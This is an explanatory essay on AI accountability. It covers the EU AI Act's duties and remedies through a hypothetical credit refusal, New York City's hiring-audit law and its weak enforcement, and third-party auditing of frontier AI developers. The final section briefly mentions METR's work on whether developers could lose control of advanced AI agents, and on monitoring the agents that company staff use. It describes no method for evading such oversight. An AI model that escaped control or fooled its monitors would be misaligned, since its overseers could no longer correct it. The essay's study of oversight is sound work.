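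Incident reporting schemes try to get around this by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. In the best-known example, American pilots have been able since 1976 to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. It does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

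In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue outside researchers or close their accounts for testing the companies' systems in good faith. This safe harbor is easier to defend than one that protects the company, because the researchers did not cause the faults they report.

The main objection to safe harbours is that they excuse harm. The bank could wrongly refuse 160 people, confess, and keep the €200,000 it saved on checks without being fined. An obvious reply is to waive the whole fine only if the bank tells all 160 people and compensates them. At €1,000 each, compensation would cost the bank €160,000, but staying silent costs it only €100,000 on average, so a bank that thinks only about money would still not report.

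No discount can solve this while p is 0.1. Confessing has to cost less than €100,000 to encourage reporting, but more than €200,000 to discourage the breach. With the better records, silence costs €225,000. The regulator could then replace the full fine with a reduced fine of €50,000 for a bank that confesses and pays €160,000 in compensation. The total of €210,000 is less than the cost of silence but more than the bank saved. So safe harbours work best where a regulator already has a good chance of proving a breach without them. Where it does not, they are better suited to honest mistakes, from which nobody expected to gain.

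Authorities can also compel people to talk, but a criminal court may then be unable to use what they admit, as happened with the Robodebt officials.

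## How does the EU AI Act provide for each of the three?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these systems are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, policing and assessing people's creditworthiness. The courier's scoring system is therefore high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that a provider can normally argue that a listed system poses no significant risk. Article 6 rules this out for systems that profile people, as credit-scoring systems do.

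Most of the Act's duties are owed to regulators. The European Commission's original proposal contained no individual rights or remedies for affected people, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024). Lawmakers later added a right to complain and a right to an explanation.

### Which duties apply, and when

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect six days before that date and postponed the duties by 16 months.

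| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on national authorities, most penalties and general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including complaints (Article 85) and explanations (Article 86) |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
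| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 now applies before the rule that makes systems listed in Annex III high-risk. A bank could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

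The Act's treatment of older systems is a bigger gap. Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties start only if its design later changes significantly. According to the European Union's recitals, a system's date is the date its first unit went on the market. If the scoring company sold its system to one bank in 2026, it can sell the same design to other banks in 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but systems for private lenders have no such deadline.

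The exemption gives a provider a reason to keep an old design, even where a new one would make fewer mistakes. It may cover fewer systems in practice, because lenders usually refit their scoring formulas as the economy changes. But it is unclear whether refitting the same formula to newer data counts as a significant change of design.

The courier was refused in March 2026, too early for the Act to help her. Suppose instead that the scoring company launches a new system in January 2028, and that it refuses her on 9 March 2028 because of the same false rent record.

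### Records for the regulator

Under Article 11, the scoring company must prepare technical documentation before launch to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The documentation must cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, so it should explain why irregular income lowers a score. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider's documentation need not explain the cut-off of 600, because the bank chose it.

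Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the article lists the minimum contents of a log, including the data that led to a match and the people who verified it. For credit scoring, it requires logging only of events relevant to certain purposes, such as spotting risks and monitoring how the system operates. An entry like the one for the courier's refusal, with the supplier's record number and the version of each component, would meet this standard, but a much less detailed one might too.

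The scoring company must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Both the scoring company and the bank must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. If both companies keep to the minimum, the logs of the courier's refusal could disappear in September 2028, while the documentation would survive until January 2038. OQ's dispute with SCHUFA took more than five years to reach a ruling. An expert appointed that late in the courier's case could find out how the formula worked, but not whose rent payment it had used.

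Six months is a minimum, and an applicant could argue that the appropriate period for lending lasts as long as people can sue over a refusal. Banks also have to keep their logs with the records that financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them for longer. That rule doesn't cover logs held by a scoring company that is not a financial institution. Longer retention increases the risk to people's privacy, since the files contain their bank statements. A duty to preserve the log of any disputed decision would protect most claimants without keeping everybody's data for years. The Act comes close to this for systems supervised by the Commission's AI Office, which can order a company to retain data that the Office needs for an assessment. The Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms, so a national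 authority would still handle the courier's case.

The scoring company must give these national regulators, called market surveillance authorities, its documentation and logs if they make a reasoned request. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, another law firm's guide, authorities can also see the data used to train and test the system, and can demand the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other ways of testing have proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. The courier, journalists and researchers can't, so under the Act mainly officials can audit the system.

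### Who checks the system before launch?

Article 43 lets providers assess their own high-risk systems in every area of Annex III except biometrics. A provider of a biometric system can also choose self-assessment if it has fully applied the official technical standards. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product, which may involve an outside body. Secondary accounts, however, often state that an outside body must approve high-risk systems. *Can AI be Auditable?*, for example, includes hiring, education and government services among the areas where "notified bodies" (organisations that a member state has authorised to assess products) evaluate systems before deployment.

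Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the procedure that the scoring company would follow:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the scoring system complies.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after launch, match the documentation.

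The company then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles sold in the EU. No independent party takes part in the whole process, so it is not an audit.

The case for self-assessment comes partly from European product-safety law, under which manufacturers have long certified many products themselves and regulators inspect them once they are on sale. According to the Act's recitals, professional certifiers know product safety better than the risks of systems such as credit scoring, and it is appropriate to limit outside assessment in an initial phase. Requiring an outside assessment of every hiring tool and credit-scoring system would also be expensive, especially for small providers, and could create a long queue. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III without a new law. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article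 43*, it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Self-assessment also makes clear who has to answer, because the provider takes responsibility for compliance by signing the declaration. Assessment by an outside body might not have helped the courier. An inspector who examined the system in January 2028 would have seen the formula and the test results, but somebody else's debt appeared in the courier's file only later.

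The comparison with toys is weak in one respect, because parents can often see that a toy has broken, but applicants can't tell a wrongful refusal from a correct one. Complaints are therefore a poor substitute for inspection. The criteria are also loose. Article 9 requires that the risks remaining after safeguards be "judged to be acceptable", and under self-assessment the provider makes that judgement. Facebook's auditors had a similar problem when they tested its handling of complaints against its own definition of "timely". Self-assessment is a reasonable way to save money if authorities later inspect a fair number of systems without waiting for complaints. Otherwise, the CE mark on a credit-scoring system shows only that the provider judged its own product compliant.

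### Who has to answer?

The provider must answer to its customers and the authorities. Under Article 13, the scoring company must give the bank instructions that state how accurate the system is, which circumstances could make it fail and, where applicable, how to interpret its output. If an authority asks, the company must demonstrate that the system complies. It must also have an internal "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

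Article 25 extends the duty up the supply chain. The scoring company and the developer of its language model must agree in writing what information and technical access the developer will provide. Since July 2026 the Act has listed breaches of this article as punishable by a fine. The article covers suppliers of models, tools, services and components, among other things. The courier's problem began with data, which the article does not mention, though a company that sells payment histories may count as supplying a service.

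The bank, as deployer, must monitor the system and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty mostly concerns public bodies and companies that provide public services, but it also covers lenders that use credit scores. The bank would have to describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. The bank must send the results to the authority, but it doesn't have to show them to the courier.

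The courier's own right to an answer is in Article 86. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's page on the provision, a deployer must give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right has several limits:

- The decision must rest on the output of a system in Annex III, and systems for critical infrastructure do not count.
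- It must have legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- National or EU law can make exceptions.
- The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The last limit affects the courier most. The software refused her without human involvement, so data protection law already gives her a right to an explanation. Article 86 is more useful to an applicant when an employee made the decision after considering the score and other evidence, because the data protection right may not cover that decision.

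The Act gives neither applicant a right to a justification, so the bank would not have to defend giving missed payments so much weight. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for guidelines that would link explanations to enforcement and redress. Guidelines could make the replies more useful but could not add a remedy that the Act lacks.

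### Orders and fines

Article 79 requires an authority to investigate if it has good reason to think that a system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority can order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it within 15 working days at most. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists three ceilings for fines. The last two columns apply them to a bank with a yearly turnover of €2 billion and a small scoring company with a yearly turnover of €20 million.

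| Breach | Ceiling | Bank | Scoring company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €140 million | €1.4 million |
| Most duties of providers, deployers and others | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €600,000 |
| Misleading an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €200,000 |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts in each row for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. This protects start-ups from ruin, but it also limits the fine for a small company whose scores affect millions of people.

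Failing to keep logs is in the middle row, along with most of the breaches that a log could prove, so a company can't lower its maximum fine for those breaches by losing the evidence. The bank's maximum fine for giving an authority a misleading answer is only a third as high, so on paper it risks a smaller fine by misleading an inspector than by having no log to show.

The middle row omits the duties that matter most to the courier, which are to assess the system's impact and to explain decisions on request. Article 99 sets no maximum fine for breaching these duties and leaves the penalties to each member state. Under the amendments, the AI Office can now fine companies it supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them. Such a company could be fined up to 3% of its turnover for ignoring a request for an explanation, while the penalty for the courier's bank would depend on the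 country.

### From refusal to remedy

After the refusal of 9 March 2028, the courier could use the Act as follows:

1. **Notice (Article 26).** The bank has to tell her that it uses a high-risk system in its decisions about applicants.
2. **Explanation (Article 86).** She asks for the reasons, but because the software decided alone, her request falls under data protection law. The bank's answer mentions a missed rent payment, and she knows she has never missed one.
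3. **Complaint (Article 85).** She complains to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the financial regulator. Under the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work. The article does not entitle her to a decision on her case.
4. **Investigation (Articles 21 and 74).** If the authority takes up the complaint before the logs expire, it can obtain them and find the number of the supplier's record.
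5. **Breach (Articles 9, 10, 15 and 26).** The authority has to identify a duty that somebody broke, and this is harder than it looks. Article 10 sets quality standards for the data used to develop a system. Article 26 requires the data a deployer feeds into it to be "relevant and sufficiently representative", so far as the deployer controls them. Neither clearly requires that a rent payment in the courier's file be hers. One mismatch may break no rule in the Act, although hundreds could show that the provider had managed its risks badly.
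6. **Order and fine (Articles 79 and 99).** If the authority does find a breach, it can make the companies fix the system and pay a fine.

The Act gives the courier no right to damages or a new decision, even if the authority agrees with everything she said, so she has to rely on other laws. She can have the record corrected under data protection law, and can seek compensation under that law or national law, but not under the new product liability rules.

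Supporters of the design can reply that the Act was never meant to replace those laws. Under the Act, data protection law still applies, and complaints do not affect other remedies. The Act's records could also help her indirectly, because a court might order the bank to produce a log that would not exist without the Act. This would help only if she sues before the log expires and the court has the power to order its disclosure.

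### Standards and authorities by late 2026

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties did not yet apply, so no authority could have fined anyone for breaching them. Member states have been able to impose fines for banned practices since August 2025, and must report their fines to the Commission every year.

The technical standards and national authorities meant to make the high-risk duties workable are late. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards by August 2025, but they were still working on them in April 2026. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but those that do are presumed to comply with the duties the standards cover. Authorities also need the standards to know what to check. The rules on national authorities have applied since August 2025, yet in July 2026 the European Union still cited the "delayed establishment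 of national competent authorities" as a reason for the postponement.

The postponement is defensible because, if the duties had started in August 2026, providers would have certified themselves against criteria they had largely written, and some countries would have had nobody ready to question the result. The amendments require the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. They also require adequate resources for the AI Office, though only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure".

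But the delay also enlarged the exemption for older systems. Providers can now escape the high-risk duties if they launch a design by 1 December 2027, rather than before August 2026.

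## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring software?

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, while the EU's duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, will not start until December 2027. The city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Its Local Law 144 requires employers to commission and publish an audit, but not to justify or correct what the auditor finds. The agency that enforces the law had no expertise in AI. The results therefore give some evidence of what an audit requirement achieves when answerability and enforceability are weak.

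### What employers have to do

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for a job or a promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if:

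1. the tool has undergone a bias audit within the past year,
2. information about the audit is public, and
3. candidates have received certain notices.

The auditor must be independent, and the employer posts a summary of the results on its own website. The notice has to state which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and that candidates can request another selection process. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability, although some guides for employers describe the option to ask as a right to opt out.

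The law places the duties on employers and employment agencies, although most of them rent their tools from software companies. The city has power over employers within its borders but generally not over developers based elsewhere.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer could therefore use the same software as a covered employer but escape the law because its managers give more weight to interviews. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt.

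### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For each group, the impact ratio is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

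That is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies have used since long before AI hiring tools existed. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages the group whether or not anyone intended it. With 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78 and the employer might have to justify its method. A ratio above 0.8 does not prove that the method is lawful. The rule is also unreliable for small groups. In this example, a gap of ten or more would arise by chance about one time in six even if the tool gave men and women the same chance of selection. The rule's future is uncertain. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that a federal memo in June argued against enforcing discrimination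 law on the basis of unequal results alone.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the impact ratio but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without violating this law. The law's supporters expected publicity to reduce bias, because job seekers could avoid biased employers and employers would look for fairer tools.

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the women's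 ratio for interviews is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25, but the published audit would not need to mention this.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The students found no audit report for some 95% of the employers, but this does not show that all of those employers were breaking the law. An employer without a report might not have used a hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool did not "substantially assist" its managers. It might have posted the report where the students could not find it, and it could lawfully have sent the notice by email. Other employers may well have been in breach, for example because they had never heard of the law or had decided to keep a completed audit private. Wright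 and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell from a missing report or notice whether an employer is complying.

The cause is a lack of answerability. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, they don't have to tell anyone what they decided or why, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Anyone who sues for discrimination could use a published impact ratio of 0.6 as evidence, and no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish their results. The published audits are therefore probably not a fair sample, since an employer with a bad result has the most to gain from withholding it or deciding that its tool is exempt. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8.

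### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. There was no central register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the 96% figure because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to put the audit in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone.

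Missing data made many of the ratios unreliable. Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and auditors leave out those who decline when they calculate the ratios. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and a few audits left out far more people than they counted.

In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The table follows the method of Gerchick and colleagues, who assumed everyone with missing data belonged to one group and calculated that group's best and worst possible results.

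| The 20 applicants of unknown sex | Women who advance | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 45 of 100 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All women, all rejected | 45 of 120 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| All women, all selected | 65 of 120 | 0.54 | 1.08 |

The published ratio of 0.90 satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio could be 0.75, which would fail it. It could also be above 1, which would mean the tool favours women.

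Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. So the audits do not show that most tools are biased, but many also fail to show that a tool meets the four-fifths rule.

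The law also lets an employer rely on figures that have little to do with its own hiring. An auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if each has its own cut-off score. Gerchick and colleagues suspected that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies had published results from the same underlying analysis. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, as 16% of the reports did. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which will make any tool look fair to every group.

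Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, the law's first six months, about how the audits worked in practice. Auditors described great difficulty in getting data from employers and software companies, and the interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The study is better evidence of what the problems were than of how common they were, because it included only people willing to talk, and some firms that had published audits declined to take part. But the difficulty with data is unsurprising given the text of the law. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur note that the city's rules leave it largely to the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

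### Two complaints in two years

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It received two complaints about hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (Leung, 2026). In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work over the same period and called the enforcement "ineffective".

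The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, to try to file a complaint, and only three reached the right agency. Leung reports that eight went to the state's Department of Labor, and that the operator told the remaining caller to complain to the employer. Better call handling would not have solved the whole problem, because a candidate who gets no notice usually doesn't know that software ranked her. The employers most clearly in breach are therefore the least likely to attract a complaint.

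DCWP had also checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had a formal workbook for such checks and could get help from the city's technology office, but used neither in these cases.

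Both reviews probably missed the worst offenders, because neither covered employers that used a tool without publishing an audit. DCWP took its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The 17 potential violations therefore came from companies that had at least tried to comply.

Leung gives the penalties as up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of use counted separately. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, though the law does not specify whether a violation is per tool, per applicant or per job posting. An audit costs roughly $10,000 to $75,000 or more, by Leung's estimate. A full year of fines would therefore cost far more than complying, but employers had little reason to expect any fines.

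### The agency's defence and its new leadership

Six months before the Comptroller's report, DCWP's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the task (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The agency had chosen an "education-first approach". This is a reasonable defence of the staff and a serious criticism of the law, which gave a technical job to an agency without the means to do it.

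In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is not very reassuring, because DCWP had done little to look for violations. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

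Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since appointed Sam Levine, who had directed consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, to lead DCWP. In April, the law firm Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess how they comply. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the agency had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and recommended that companies list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City Council has also ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, in *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026).

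These changes make enforcement more likely, but none of them is a penalty for a missing or faulty bias audit. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in June 2025.

In a separate campaign in February 2026, DCWP (2026) announced citywide inspections of employment agencies and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them within a week. DCWP knew whom to inspect because these agencies have to register with the city. It has no equivalent list of employers that use hiring software, because they do not have to register.

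### What employers and auditors object to

Employers can fairly complain that publishing a poor ratio exposes them to a legal risk that a silent competitor avoids. They also can't fill the gaps in the data by themselves, because they can't force applicants to state their race. And the law does not require any audit of human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Job seekers gain only if the people who replace the software choose more fairly, and no published ratio would show whether they do.

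Auditors mostly object to the measurements. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, one of the most active auditors under the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, of another auditing firm, Eticas, raise problems with the data, the demographic categories and the impact ratios in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). Such firms would earn more from longer audits, but their criticism of the median is still correct. The law allows auditors to test more than the minimum, but an employer has little reason to pay for extra tests when the results could be used against it in court.

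### Which part was missing?

The failures involve different parts of accountability, and so do the possible remedies. Several remedies in the table come from the ten recommendations Gerchick and colleagues made for future laws.

| Failure | Part of accountability | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing demographic data, pooled results and random test scores | Auditability | Publish the range of possible ratios, and test the cut-off the employer really uses |
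| Auditors cannot get data from software companies | Auditability | A legal right of access that covers the tool's developer |
| Employers decide in private that the law does not cover them | Answerability | Make every large employer declare which tools it uses and why any are exempt |
| Nobody has to justify a low ratio | Answerability | Require a written justification for any ratio below 0.8 |
| DCWP waits for complaints from people who cannot detect a breach | Enforceability | A public register of audits, with routine inspections |

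Suppose the courier moves to New York and applies for a job as a dispatcher, and the employer's software ranks her 180th out of 200. Even if the employer fully obeys Local Law 144, she gets only a table of ratios, perhaps drawn mostly from other companies' applicants, and a notice that the employer uses the tool. The law gives her no right to learn why she ranked 180th. If the women's ratio is 0.6, the law doesn't require the employer to defend it to her or to DCWP. She could take the table to a lawyer or to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the law against discrimination. The audit can then be valuable evidence, but any remedy has to come from a different law and forum.

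Stricter enforcement alone would have produced more tables of this kind. Requiring each employer to declare which tools it uses seems the most useful first step, because it would cost little and DCWP would know where to inspect. It would also be easier to punish an employer for a false declaration than for a private, unrecorded decision.

A pass mark of 0.8 is harder to defend. It would finally give DCWP a result to enforce, but it would also give employers a strong reason to choose data that makes their tools look fair, and small employers could fail by chance. A duty to justify low ratios would be fairer. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 could show that the gap came from a small sample or that the tool measured something the job required. If the employer could show neither, DCWP could order it to stop using the tool.

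## How accountable are the companies that build the most advanced models?

New York's auditors struggled to get data from the companies that built the hiring tools. The company that scored the courier could have the same difficulty with its own supplier if the language model that summarised her bank statements came from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most advanced models. The developer may have thousands of business customers, and a small scoring company can do little to make it explain a mislabelled payment.

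The newest rules for frontier developers mostly address much larger harms. A California law, for example, covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Almost anyone could be harmed in such an incident, but nobody has received a decision they could question, so it is less obvious who the forum is than with the refused loan.

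### Four levels of assurance

Most outside assessments of frontier models use only public products and information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that this is not enough, partly because readers cannot tell whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. They propose audits with secure access to non-public information, and four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much a reader must still take on trust.

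| Level | What the auditor works from | What the conclusion can support |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited examination of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Claims about that system, if the company's information is right |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Claims about risks across the company |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the company's systems, procedures and risks | Firmer claims about the company as a whole |
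| AAL-4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | A finding that the company did not deceive the auditor about anything important |

Suppose a developer says it monitors every AI agent its staff use. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitoring software on the agents the company presents. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview staff and compare their answers with internal records. The auditor could rule out a second group of agents that the company had hidden only at AAL-4.

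Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

Under the proposal, unlike in the EU's platform audits, auditors would set their own criteria instead of adopting the company's. Audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and a conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess frontier models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing. But the paper's criticism of current practice applies to their own work too.

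### Evaluators inside the companies

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

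In October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, which its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

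Anthropic selected METR, which is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies. METR does use significant amounts of free tokens, the units of text that these companies charge customers for. No law requires Anthropic to keep the evaluators, so it can end the arrangement.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four "embedded" assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each has an agreed scope and the right to publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay may matter as much as a redaction, because developers replace their models every few months and a warning about a retired model is of little use. OpenAI chose these assessors too, and they have access because the company agreed to it.

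### What METR could publish

METR's largest published study of a single company under such terms examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until the end of October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The study was closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1.

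METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can check only part of this. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so a sceptic could still argue, based on the index alone, that little had changed.

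METR had access to more information than the index draws on, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. The public still has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

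Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, since faster competitors could increase the danger that METR was studying. But Anthropic alone decided which information was too helpful to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish a redacted audit report and give the full one to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but supports a call for Congress to subpoena the company. Either step would let someone other than Anthropic and METR judge whether the redactions were justified.

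Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through the work, in which METR would have examined how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This limits the audit more than a redaction does, because METR had read the redacted evidence and could take it into account, while nobody outside the company knows what the check would have found.

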